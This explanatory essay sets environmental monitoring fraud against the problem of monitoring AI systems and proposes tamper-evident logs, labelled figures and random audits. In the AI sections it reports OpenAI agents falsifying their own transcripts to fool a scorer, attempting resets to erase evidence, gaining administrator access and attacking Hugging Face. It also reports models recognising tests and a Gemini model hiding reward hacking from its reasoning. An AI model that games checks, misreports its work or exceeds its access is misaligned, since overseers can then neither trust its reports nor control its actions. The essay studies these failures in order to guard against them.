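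The equipment got worse, and in May 2010 staff cut the plant's output at least once because even the biased monitors showed emissions close to the limit. The managers then ordered larger adjustments to the monitors. The readings went into the plant's quarterly reports to state and federal regulators, and prosecutors charged the reports for the third and fourth quarters of 2010 as false statements.

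The relative accuracy audit should have caught the tampering. An outside company carried one out in the summer of 2009 while state officials watched, but Baker had told Paterson to return the monitors to their true readings beforehand. The monitors passed, and Paterson lowered them again soon afterwards. The same thing happened in 2010, so neither result reflected how the monitors read during the rest of the year. The daily calibrations didn't stop the scheme either, because the constant part of the bias was too small to set off alarms, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Berkshire Power Technician Sentenced for Conspiring to Tamper*.

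The scheme came to light because Wood Group, whose employees had made the adjustments, led the disclosure to regulators (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *Western Massachusetts Power Plant Owner and Management Companies Agree to Plead*, 2016). In March 2009, a new plant manager from the contractor had objected to the false claims about availability and kept notes of the conversations. The notes reached the head of the management company, who left the general manager in charge of dealings with the grid operator. The notes concerned electricity, not emissions, but a serious inquiry into the general manager's conduct might have uncovered both frauds two years sooner.

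The owner and the management company pleaded guilty in May 2016. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Western Massachusetts Power Plant Owner and Management Companies Sentenced for Tampering*, a judge ordered the owner to pay $3.5 million and the management company $750,000, partly as fines and partly to replace polluting wood stoves. The two also agreed to pay the federal energy regulator about $3 million for the false availability claims. Wood Group's successor settled a civil case for $1.3 million. Baker and Paterson, who had both worked for the contractor, received 30 months and one year of probation, respectively. None of these announcements mentions a charge against the general manager.

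### The records a power station must keep

US monitoring rules require plants to keep records, generally for at least three years, that should make such fraud harder. A plant must keep the measurements behind its reported figures so that an inspector can redo the calculations. It must also attach a code to every hourly value showing where the value came from. For example, 01 means it came from the main monitor, 06 means it is the average of the hours on either side of a gap, and 12 means it is the maximum potential concentration. A maintenance log must record the date, time and nature of every test, adjustment and repair. A named representative must question the people responsible for the data and then certify each quarterly report under penalty of law.

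The codes would not have exposed the bias at Berkshire, because they would still have correctly listed the main monitor as the source of the data. Recalculating from the retained measurements would have produced the same false figures. The certificate gave no assurance, because the plant's designated representative was the general manager who had ordered the tampering.

The daily calibration results could have revealed more. Staff left the constant part of the bias in place during these tests, so the results should have been low day after day. If an untampered monitor were equally likely to read high or low each day, independently of other days, the probability of 30 low results in a row would be about one in a billion. Real monitors drift, so a long run of low results proves little by itself. But a run that stopped just before the audit and resumed just after it would have been hard to explain.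 Someone would have had to check the size and direction of each error, as well as whether the monitor passed, to find this pattern.

A truthful maintenance log would also have shown the adjustments. The rules allowed staff to adjust a monitor only towards the known value of the test gas. However, the people who make the adjustments often keep the log themselves. An unannounced audit, which the rules permit, would have been a more direct test.

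### Southern Water

English sewage works rely largely on samples instead of continuous monitors. The Environment Agency, the regulator, used to collect the samples that show whether a works meets its permit. In 2009 it handed the job to the water companies under a scheme called operator self-monitoring. Southern Water, which serves part of southern England, had 365 works, about 300 of them with numerical limits on what they could discharge.

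The scheme was lenient about missing samples. A small sewage works sometimes has no treated wastewater flowing when the sampler arrives. Under Environment Agency guidance, such a "no flow" visit counted as a pass and nobody had to come back, although a separate sampling programme under European law required a new visit. Unlike the English scheme, the American rule for smokestacks treats a long gap in readings as a sign that the stack was probably dirty.

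Southern Water's staff took advantage of this between 2010 and 2017. Ofwat (2019), the industry's economic regulator, described how employees predicted sampling dates that were supposed to be confidential, circulated lists of them and made sure there was no treated wastewater to sample on those days. Some felt pressure from senior managers to do so. For 2015–16, the company reported that only 2 of its 293 treatment works had failed, and called this its best performance ever.

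Ofwat linked the amount companies could charge customers to their performance, so good figures were worth a lot of money. From 2015 Southern Water faced a penalty if fewer than 97.7% of its works complied. It had 293 works, so the seventh failure would have triggered the penalty. The eighth and ninth would each have added about £6.4 million, up to a cap of £16.8 million a year. A few samples at small works could therefore cost the company millions.

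Ofwat began investigating after the Environment Agency told it in December 2016 about problems with Southern Water's compliance data. In June 2017 Ofwat used its legal powers to demand internal documents. While retrieving old emails to comply, Southern Water found some in which staff discussed how to avoid samples. The company hired outside lawyers, who ran keyword searches on about three million emails and attachments and identified more than 100,000 documents for review.

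The company then compared each no-flow event with automatic readings from the works, records of tanker movements and other sampling data. Staff weren't thinking about these systems when they avoided the samples, and had left traces in them. Utility Week's *Breakdown* gives a total of 584 events, of which the company rated 71 as having a medium probability of being artificial and others as having a high probability.

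Secret sampling dates should have prevented the fraud, but people who knew the schedule worked too closely with those who ran the works. The regulator could also have checked for an unusual number of no-flow events, for example by comparing them with those in the European programme, where avoiding a visit only postponed it. The comparison would need care, because the European samples were collected over 24 hours and a small works is more likely to be dry at one moment than all day. Southern Water's record also justified closer attention, since Ofwat had fined it £20.3 million in 2008 for deliberately misreporting its customer service.

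Ofwat concluded that Southern Water had deliberately misreported its performance and that its board had failed to ensure adequate controls. It set a penalty of £37.7 million but reduced it to £3 million, mainly because the company agreed to give customers £31.7 million in rebates. The company also had to return £91.2 million to customers for the performance penalties its false figures had helped it avoid. Ofwat announced the £126 million package as the largest it had ever imposed, but the company would have owed almost three-quarters of that if it had reported honestly.

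In July 2021 a criminal court fined Southern Water £90 million, then a record, after it pleaded guilty to 51 offences of illegally discharging sewage between 2010 and 2015. The Environment Agency had treated the samples the company had avoided as a separate matter.

### What England has decided about self-monitoring

The British government has decided to end operator self-monitoring, but as of December 2026 it has not replaced it. It made the commitment in 2025 and repeated it in the environment department's white paper, *A New Vision for Water* (Defra, January 2026). The replacement, "Open Monitoring", would use more automatic measurement and publish data in near-real time. In the white paper, the government promises only to "pursue options" on inspections and outside checks of the data.

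In March 2026 an MP asked whether the department had set an end date. The minister gave none in his written answer, *Water* (Hardy, 2026), and said officials were working out how to move to an "independently verified" model. Another answer, *Water Companies* (Hardy, 2026), described the cost estimates in April as early and indicative. On November 4 a parliamentary committee was still waiting for the government's transition plan and Water Bill. In *Reforming the water sector* (EFRA Committee, 2026), the committee called for "sufficient verification of data supplied by companies". The government had promised the bill by the end of the year. On December 2 an opposition party called for the environment secretary to resign if the bill did not appear in time (Liberal Democrats, *DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill*).

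Even Water UK, which represents the water companies, wants operator self-monitoring to end. Its *Monitoring and operator self-monitoring* lists the current safeguards, which include random sampling times, no notice to staff at the works, independent laboratories and unannounced inspections by the Environment Agency, but argues that the public has no faith in the results. Self-monitoring can therefore lose its value to honest companies as well, because the public doesn't believe their good figures.

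More automatic data will not fully replace sampling, so the government still has to decide who takes the samples. According to Water UK, the new river monitors aren't precise enough to check substances such as ammonia against the strict limits in permits, and they measure only some of the pollutants that permits cover.

### Logs that reveal later changes

No published account of OpenAI's or Anthropic's monitoring suggests that either company has falsified its figures, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if one had. A team could delete an embarrassing transcript, change a reviewer's verdict or lower a severity grade after learning that the case would count towards a published total.

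A developer can make records harder to falsify by keeping complete logs where the team being reported on cannot alter them. The servers that run the AI system would send each transcript straight to separate storage controlled by another part of the company or an outside body. The monitoring team could read the entries and add its verdicts, but could not edit or delete anything. Similarly, Southern Water's automatic readings were useful evidence because they existed for other purposes, outside the sampling records.

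Whoever controls the storage could still change it, so the log also needs a way to reveal alterations. A common method is a hash chain. A hash function is a calculation that turns any text into a short number, or fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and a change to a single letter gives a completely different one. The log then works as follows:

1. The system calculates a fingerprint of the first entry.
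2. It combines that fingerprint with the second entry and calculates a new one from both.
3. It continues in this way, so each fingerprint depends on every earlier entry.
4. At regular intervals, it sends the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as a regulator.
5. An auditor later recalculates the chain from the stored entries and compares the result with the outsider's copy.

A simplified example shows why this works. The entries are hourly readings, and the first fingerprint is the first reading. Each fingerprint after that is the remainder after multiplying the previous one by 31, adding the new reading and dividing by 997. Someone later changes the second reading from 210 to 180.

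| Hour | Original reading | Original fingerprint | Altered reading | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 210 | 428 | 180 | 398 |
| 3 | 195 | 502 | 195 | 569 |
| 4 | 205 | 812 | 205 | 895 |

The regulator has 812 on file but the auditor calculates 895, so someone has changed the log. This formula is so simple that a forger could adjust another reading to bring the total back to 812. Real hash functions produce numbers dozens of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that produces the same number.

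Without the outside copy, a forger who controls the log could change an entry, recalculate every later fingerprint and leave a chain that looks intact. The copy has to be recent, because a forger can still rewrite anything added since the last fingerprint was sent out. If the system sends one every hour, a forger can rewrite at most the last hour of entries.

The outside auditor doesn't need to see any transcripts, since nobody can recover the text from a fingerprint. If the company builds the chain from a fingerprint of each transcript and keeps those fingerprints, it can delete a customer's data without breaking the chain. The auditor can then see that the company removed a transcript, but not what it contained.

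A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. At Berkshire the monitors were biased before the data system recorded anything, so a chain would have preserved the false readings. Southern Water's no-flow records were in a sense accurate, because there was no flow. A chain also can't reveal a session that never entered the log, so an auditor needs a separate count of sessions to compare with the log. Detecting entries that were false from the start takes outside evidence, such as an unannounced test, an informant or the satellite readings that researchers have compared with Chinese power plants' reports.

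### When the agent writes the false entry

An AI agent, unlike a gas analyser, writes much of its own log, including its messages, its reasoning and its account of what it did. An agent with enough access to the computer it runs on may be able to interfere with the rest. A record can therefore be false even if everyone at the company is honest. Keeping the log out of the staff's reach doesn't prevent this if the agent can corrupt an entry before it arrives, so the part of the system that records the agent's actions has to be out of the agent's reach as well.

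This happened on a small scale during the Hugging Face incident in July 2026. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' conduct. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another during a test of hacking skills. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

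Many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks and were looking for another way to get a passing score. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any solution obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false entries about the agents' actions. In one, a command that should have printed a particular word is shown printing a different one.

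All the false entries the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, and they saw no agent use one to pass a task. Where agents explained their interest in tampering, they wanted to fool the scorer, not people. They also showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning, in which they often stated plainly what they were doing. OpenAI's scorer didn't check the transcripts in the way the agents feared, but their belief that it did was enough to motivate them. Any developer that uses transcripts to grade its agents therefore gives them a reason to falsify the evidence that the monitor later reads.

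The 7% figure is probably too low. The investigators used an AI model to search for false entries, and it missed several that they knew about, including some by the agent that had set up the message board. More sophisticated tampering would be harder to find, but the investigators considered it unlikely because they would have expected to see some intermediate attempts between the crude tests and a perfect forgery.

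Missing data left other questions open:

- **Gaps in the transcripts.** The set covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board from July 7 to July 13. Some transcripts broke off early, and some agents' computing environments had reset, which erased recent activity. Some agents had tried to trigger such resets for that very purpose. The investigators saw no sign that they succeeded, but a success might have removed the evidence.
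- **The message board.** OpenAI copied it on July 20. By July 19 agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it, so they could have changed old messages. The investigators thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. A hash chain with fingerprints stored elsewhere would have answered the question.
- **Timing.** The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators had to reconstruct these, and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions.
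- **The period covered.** OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 to July 13. Agents went on to compromise more of its own infrastructure after that, and the investigators did not examine those events.

To estimate how much their set of transcripts was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated that agents in the set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. The set had been much smaller at first, with about 285 transcripts, and OpenAI supplied more after the investigators pointed out its limits.

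The investigators also had far too much text to read, with transcripts often running to millions of tokens (word fragments), so they relied heavily on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. The model made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it tended to adopt the agents' point of view. It had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators found no case in which it lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. Several consistent kinds of evidence support their broad findings, but anecdotes they could not check by hand deserve more caution.

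### Labels on published figures

The hourly codes in a power station's report let readers separate measurements from estimates. A developer could do the same for its published figures. Take the company from the earlier example, which monitored 85% of 10 million sessions and used the worst-case rate for the rest. If its monitoring catches 40% of real cases, its total of 30,425 would break down like this:

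| How the company obtained the number | Cases |
|---|---|
| Reviewers confirmed them | 170 |
| Estimated, to allow for cases the monitoring missed | 255 |
| Assumed, for sessions that nobody monitored | 30,000 |

These labels let readers use the assumed cases to judge the gap in coverage without mistaking them for known incidents. Each figure should also state the period it covers, the version of the monitor and whether it includes deliberate tests by staff. Coverage figures should state whether the traffic actually went through a monitor or was only eligible to, as METR's estimates for OpenAI did.

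Wijk and colleagues used a simple label of this kind in their own report. OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty excerpts of the agents' original reasoning, so they paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets to distinguish them from the agents' own words.

A company could still apply a false label, just as every hour of biased data at Berkshire would have carried the code for a genuine measurement. But a label is specific enough for an auditor to test. If a company reports that reviewers confirmed 170 cases, the auditor can ask for the 170 transcripts, with each reviewer's name and the date of each decision, and check them against the log. The official who certifies the figures should be able to make the same check, and after Berkshire it would be sensible to choose someone who doesn't manage the team that produced them.

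## Conduct that changes when it is being measured

A complete and accurate record can still mislead, because conduct may be better while someone is measuring it. Detecting this requires a second source of data that covers the unmeasured periods. Satellites provide such data for outdoor air in the United States.

### A published sampling calendar

US law limits particulate matter, the tiny solid and liquid particles in outdoor air. Many monitoring stations measure it by drawing air through a filter, which a technician collects and a laboratory weighs. This is expensive, so EPA let many stations sample only every sixth day and published each year's sampling dates in advance. Zou (2021) used these dates in *Unwatched Pollution* to test whether the air was dirtier on the five days between samples.

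A satellite passed over each station at about 10:30 every morning and recorded how much sunlight the particles blocked. Zou compared sampling days, which came every sixth day, with other days at 1,193 stations between 2001 and 2013. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on sampling days, about the same as the gap between weekdays and weekends. The other five days did not differ significantly from one another. Weather and the working week don't follow a six-day cycle, so they can't easily explain the dip.

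Zou found no gap near stations that sampled every day, or near more than 800 stations that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants without a legal limit. In both cases, nobody had a reason to adjust emissions to the schedule. Where stations closed, a gap of about 2.1% disappeared because pollution rose on the former sampling days and changed little on the others. Polluters therefore seem to have cut emissions on sampling days rather than moved them to other days.

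An average gap of 1.6% would rarely change whether an area meets the limit. But the gap was close to zero when the air had been clean and exceeded 7% when a county's average in the previous month had been above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time. Suppose a station averages 14.5 micrograms on sampling days and the air is 7% dirtier on the other five days of each six-day cycle. The true average is about 15.3 micrograms, so an area that breaks the limit would appear to meet it if the gap lasted long enough.

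The evidence on who changed their behavior is less direct. Both local governments and factories can suffer if an area exceeds the limit, and local agencies know last month's readings, which factories usually don't. The agencies' air-quality alerts ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 of these alerts from 2004 to 2013 and found that agencies were 10% more likely to issue one on a sampling day. The sampling schedule seems to have influenced only about 100 of them, probably too few to explain a gap across more than a thousand stations.

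Some factories probably adjusted too. Large gaps were more common in counties with many makers of wood products, which run at about 60% of capacity and so can move work between days fairly easily. Doing so would be costly for coal power stations, which often run around the clock. The link between wood products and large gaps is only a correlation, and the study doesn't identify any factory that followed the calendar.

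### The Inspector General's report

The EPA's Office of Inspector General, the agency's independent internal auditor, repeated the analysis with data from 2014 to 2020. It reported in *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) that fine-particle pollution was about 4% higher when daily stations were offline and about 9% higher when stations that sample every third day were offline. These results do not match Zou's very well.

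| Sampling schedule | Zou, 2001–2013 | EPA OIG, 2014–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | No gap | About 4% |
| Every third day | Under 0.3%, not significant | About 9% |
| Every sixth day | 1.6% | Inconclusive |

The first row compares two different tests. Zou looked for a six-day pattern near stations that sampled daily, while the Inspector General compared days when such stations worked with days when they didn't. A daily station has no scheduled days off, so a gap there would have to come from outages, such as the shutdowns on alert days that Mu, Rubin and Zou found.

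The difference in the second row is harder to explain. The periods and data differ, and the only explanatory variable in the Inspector General's national comparison was whether the station was operating. If stations in dirty areas missed more samples than stations in clean ones, dirty areas would count for more in the offline average, producing a gap even if nobody changed their behavior. The pollution estimates also came from a model that combined satellite and weather data with ground-station readings, which are missing on offline days. The Inspector General acknowledged that the simple method, and outliers such as wildfire smoke, could make the percentages inaccurate.

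A second analysis tests each station separately, which avoids mixing clean and dirty areas. Of 423 intermittent stations, 151 (35.7%) had significantly worse air when offline and only 17 had significantly better air. Chance would have produced roughly equal numbers. Of 609 daily stations, 22 had significantly worse air when offline and 24 had significantly better air, so the 4% figure for daily stations deserves much less confidence than the finding about intermittent ones. If air quality during offline periods had counted, 31 stations that met the 2024 limit would have exceeded it.

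The Inspector General found no evidence of malicious behaviour at any particular station. EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the report's findings, but did not share those analyses with the Inspector General. Industry representatives had also told EPA that it would not be economical to check when stations are online and adjust production to match.

EPA nevertheless agreed to stop posting the calendar on its website, and did so in December 2024. It now gives the dates to state, local and tribal agencies and to others who need them. This makes the dates harder for factories to learn, but the local agencies whose warnings followed the calendar in Zou's data still receive it. Anyone who learns one sampling date can work out the rest as long as the cycle stays regular.

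Live readings can be as useful to a polluter as a monitoring schedule. EPA OIG describes a Texas company that received a state monitor's data every five minutes and, according to a news report, changed its emissions when the readings rose. Oklahoma had given one of the company's plants similar access but withdrew it after receiving a similar allegation.

### Cars that recognised the test

Zou mentions Volkswagen as an example of what polluters can do when they know how a regulator will test them. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University put portable analysers in two Volkswagen diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Both cars had met the US limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, but on the road they emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the limit. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its software recognised the official test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and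 fully ran the pollution controls only during the test. More laboratory tests, however accurate, would have produced the same result.

### Developers who know when the inspectors are coming

An AI developer could prepare for a visit from outside assessors much as Berkshire Power prepared for its audits. It could lower the monitor's threshold, put more reviewers on duty or take permissions away from its riskiest agents, then reverse these changes when the assessors left. Nothing published suggests that OpenAI did this before METR and Redwood Research examined its monitoring in July 2026. But such an examination can hardly be a surprise, since the evaluators need accounts, documents and time with staff.

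Stored transcripts let assessors check how a company monitored its system before it knew they were coming, an option that smokestack inspectors lack. Assessors can choose past weeks at random and ask for the transcripts, flags and reviewers' decisions from those weeks. The company can't go back and monitor those weeks more carefully. If coverage or the number of confirmed cases changed sharply in the week the company learned of the visit, the change would resemble the difference in pollution between sampling days and other days. This check works only if the company kept the records and nobody could alter them afterwards.

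### Models that recognise a test

An AI system may behave differently during a test even when the developer runs the test honestly. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests, but a language model can learn in training to recognize tests without anyone intending it, because test scenarios tend to have features that real work lacks, such as an easy opportunity to misbehave.

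In March 2026 OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a study of models that reason about how somement might grade or monitor them. The researchers gave misalignment tests to copies of o3, a reasoning model from 2025, taken from different stages of its training. The share of responses in which the model wrote that it seemed to be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over a part of training that was meant to improve its abilities and contained no such tests. The researchers have also seen reasoning about grading and monitoring increase during the training of newer models.

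In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, the share of responses that mentioned grading or monitoring kept growing while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. Incentives did matter. In another test, the model's awareness of the test increased over training when it learned that a high score would stop the company from deploying it, but not when a low score would stop deployment.

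A model that is aware of being measured can behave well for the wrong reason. In one response, the model had been told not to use code for its calculations. It considered using code anyway, then noted that anyone who inspected the session would see this, and obeyed. A model that reasons this way may disobey when it believes that nobody will look. OpenAI's researchers give the example of a model that handles sensitive data and concludes that the company probably isn't keeping logs, which is roughly the situation for customers with zero data retention.

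The effect on a test result depends on how often the model recognises the test:

measured rate = a × rate when aware + (1 − a) × rate when unaware

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs when it is unaware that it is being tested, and never when it is aware. If it is aware in 20.6% of test runs, the measured rate of misbehaviour would be 4.0%, which is slightly too low. If it is aware in 90% of them, the measured rate would be 0.5%, a tenth of the rate when unaware.

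Testers can't simply solve this equation for the rate when unaware, because they know only how often the model mentions a test. They also can't assume that awareness makes a model look better. OpenAI's researchers point out that a model could recognise a test but wrongly conclude that it rewards following every instruction, even a dangerous one. In several tests, o3 misbehaved about as often as before even though it reasoned more about grading. Zou's gap has a predictable direction because factories had only one reason to adjust on sampling days, whereas a result from an AI test may be too low or too high.

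### Testing on real conversations

Models seem to reason about monitoring much less often in ordinary use. OpenAI's researchers searched samples of real traffic and confirmed such reasoning by hand in about 0.01% of conversations with the coding agent Codex inside the company, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. These two rates come from different models and are not comparable. They also can't be compared directly with o3's 20.6%, which comes from scenarios built to tempt a model and covers a narrower kind of remark. The model gave no sign in any of the confirmed cases that it had identified the conversation as real use.

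A developer can test a new model on real conversations. It removes identifying details from a sample of past conversations, cuts each one off just before the AI's reply and has the new model write that reply. A judge then compares the new replies with the old ones. The user's request is genuine, so it contains none of the clues that a test author leaves by accident. The developer can also use the sample to estimate how common each kind of misbehaviour will be. Invented scenarios can't provide this estimate, because whoever writes them decides how often the model has a chance to misbehave.

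The method has limits. Crude removal of personal details can leave gaps or placeholders that suggest a test. An agent's next action depends on files, websites and other programs, so the developer has to restore or imitate them, and an unconvincing imitation also suggests a test. Rare misbehaviour is as hard to measure as in any random sample, and few replayed conversations will give the model a chance to do anything serious, such as disabling its own monitor. Developers still need invented scenarios to study serious misbehaviour, and the results deserve less trust if the model often writes that it recognises the scenarios as tests.

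### Google's accidental penalty

If a model writes down that it suspects a test or plans to cheat, the developer can at least see the problem. Training can accidentally remove this evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

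According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the model was learning not to reward hack.

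Suppose the 26% increase means that the model hacked 1,000 tasks early in training and 1,260 at the end. It discussed 888 of the early hacks and about 801 of the later ones, which left 112 and about 459 undiscussed. A monitor that caught every discussed hack and no others would flag 10% fewer hacks, although hacking had increased by 26%. Its sensitivity would have dropped from 89% to 64%, so anyone who corrected its later flag rate with the old sensitivity would underestimate the hacking.

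Training rewards whatever raises the score, so a model penalised for reasoning about a shortcut can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of its reasoning. The penalty does not favour giving up the shortcut. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the decline. The run was small and not part of any model Google released, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

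The same thing can happen with any measurement that a developer trains on. If a model loses points whenever the monitor flags it, the flag rate will fall, but nobody can tell from that rate whether misbehaviour fell too. OpenAI's researchers faced this uncertainty with o3. Between the end of o3's capability training and its release, falsified logs in their test fell from 95.2% of responses to 0.7%, and reasoning about grading or monitoring fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have become more honest, or it may have stopped writing such thoughts down. The researchers were still looking for a way to tell which.

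### What the remedies cost

Continuous measurement leaves no unmonitored days on which conduct could differ. For particulate matter, daily measurement used to cost much more than intermittent sampling. EPA estimated in 1993 that a filter station cost about $41,000 a year if it sampled every day and $21,000 if it sampled every sixth day. Automatic monitors have since made continuous measurement cheaper. By January 2025, a continuous monitor cost an average of $22,456 a year, compared with $41,151 for one that used filters, according to EPA's Office of Inspector General. The share of stations on an intermittent schedule fell from 58% in 2014 to 20% in 2023.

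Continuous monitoring of an AI system mainly requires enough computing power to read every transcript with a capable model. Even a system that behaves well only because it expects to be monitored will then behave well wherever it is monitored. But the transcripts can't show how that system would behave unmonitored, which matters for downloaded models and for customers whose transcripts nobody keeps.

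Where continuous checking costs too much, inspectors can choose dates at random and give no notice, as they did with back-checks of factories in Gujarat, India. Zou points out that random dates are awkward for filter stations because technicians have to plan their visits, and that a random calendar drawn up in advance might leak. Southern Water's staff predicted dates that were meant to be secret. If transcripts are stored, assessors can choose the dates afterwards, so no calendar can leak, but they may need to check many weeks. If a company's monitoring lapsed in five of the past 52 weeks, four randomly chosen weeks would have only a 34% chance of including a lapse, and assessors would need to check 19 weeks for a 90% chance.

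Tests on real traffic cost money and reduce users' privacy. Readers can sometimes recognise a person or company even after names are removed, so users have reason to ask who can read the conversations and for how long. If developers rely on consent, their sample will leave out the most cautious customers, whose work may be the most sensitive.

A developer that keeps monitoring apart from training gives up an easy way to improve its model. If it finds agents deleting files without permission, it will want to train that behaviour away, and it would be strange to forbid this. It can penalise the deletion, which it can verify from the state of the files, and leave the agent's reasoning and the monitor's verdict out of the training score. This takes more work, because someone has to build a separate check for each kind of misbehaviour, and some kinds, such as deception, leave no comparable evidence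 to check.

A monitor can influence training even when nobody trains the model on it directly. OpenAI warns that developers turn misbehaviour caught in real use into new tests and then improve their models until they pass. Over several rounds, this could favour models that avoid getting caught. A developer could check for this with a second monitor whose results the training team never sees. If the first monitor's flag rate fell from one release to the next and the second's did not, the models would probably have learned to avoid the first. The second monitor would need to cover only a random sample, but the developer would have to avoid using its findings to fix the model, since each use would give it some influence over training too.

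## Who chooses, pays and can dismiss the checker

Audits, random samples and planted transcripts are more convincing when an outsider does them. But US power stations hire their own test crews, and AI developers choose which evaluators to give access to, so the outsiders have a reason to be lenient. Two studies, from India and China, show how much that incentive can matter and what happens when a government takes the choice away from the party being inspected.

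### Auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered yearly audits by outside firms for the factories most likely to pollute. The auditors visited a factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. The factory chose the auditor and paid the fee.

The system had formal safeguards. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. But auditors and factories both said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Even the average fee of about 24,000 rupees would not usually cover three visits and laboratory analysis of the samples, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator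 considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. The two-year experiment included all 473 factories in two industrial regions that were subject to audits by private firms. In each region, a random half of the factories came under new rules, which made four changes:

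1. Each factory had to use an auditor assigned at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency repeated some of the measurements at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of such a back-check, but the visits were unannounced.
4. From the start of the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings were, judged by the back-checks.

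Near the end, the same agencies also visited a random sample of factories still under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new rules, the rate of false reports was 23 percentage points lower, a fall of 80%, which would leave about 6%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the factories under the new rules. They evidently knew how to measure pollution but had more reason to report it honestly under the new rules.

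The factories' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, this would move a factory from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The figure comes from a separate survey about six months after the last audit, so it doesn't rely on the auditors' readings. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

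The researchers introduced all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. Back-checks may also have been a strong deterrent, because the chance of being checked at least once grows with each visit. An auditor who invents readings on ten visits, each with an independent 20% chance of a back-check, has an 89% chance that at least one will be checked. A regulator who copied only one change could not count on the same results. Random assignment alone, for example, might leave auditors free to collect the fee and invent readings.

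### Monitoring firms in China

Chinese city leaders are judged partly on air quality, and until 2016 their own governments ran the stations that measured it. Some officials tampered with the readings by spraying water near the sensors. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers.

The central government responded by handing nearly 1,500 stations to private firms. It divided the country's cities into 12 lots and gave two lots to each of six firms. It split most provinces between two firms, probably so that officials could compare neighbouring cities. No firm ran stations in its home city. The environment ministry chose the firms through a national tender and covered their operating costs, so a city could neither choose its monitor nor pay it for the monitoring.

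But cities could still buy other things from these firms, which were major suppliers of environmental equipment. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, used government procurement records to check whether cities did so. After the reform, the probability that a city had given a contract to its own monitoring firm rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The researchers found this effect in cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted, but not in cities whose leaders were too old.

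Once a city had signed such a contract, its stations reported cleaner air, but satellite measurements showed no change. The researchers roughly estimate that collusion undid 65% to 130% of any improvement the reform brought in those cities. Officials also took fewer air pollution enforcement actions against companies within 15 kilometres of a station, relative to companies 30 to 45 kilometres away. Enforcement over noise and water pollution did not change in this way, so the cities had not become more lenient in general.

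This evidence is less direct than the Gujarat experiment because cities chose whether and when to sign contracts. Satellite measurements are also less precise than ground-station measurements, and the statistics don't prove that any particular firm made a bargain. But an innocent explanation would have to account for why the ground readings became cleaner while the satellite data didn't change, and why the results differed between younger and older leaders.

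The reform made the monitors independent when they were appointed, but it didn't stop the cities from building new ties with them. The government could have barred each firm from other business in the cities it monitored, but Fisman and colleagues suggest that it may not have done so for fear of deterring bidders. Even with such a ban, cities could have offered other favours, such as jobs for the firm's staff. Back-checks help because they can expose false readings even if nobody knows how the city influenced the monitor.

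### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

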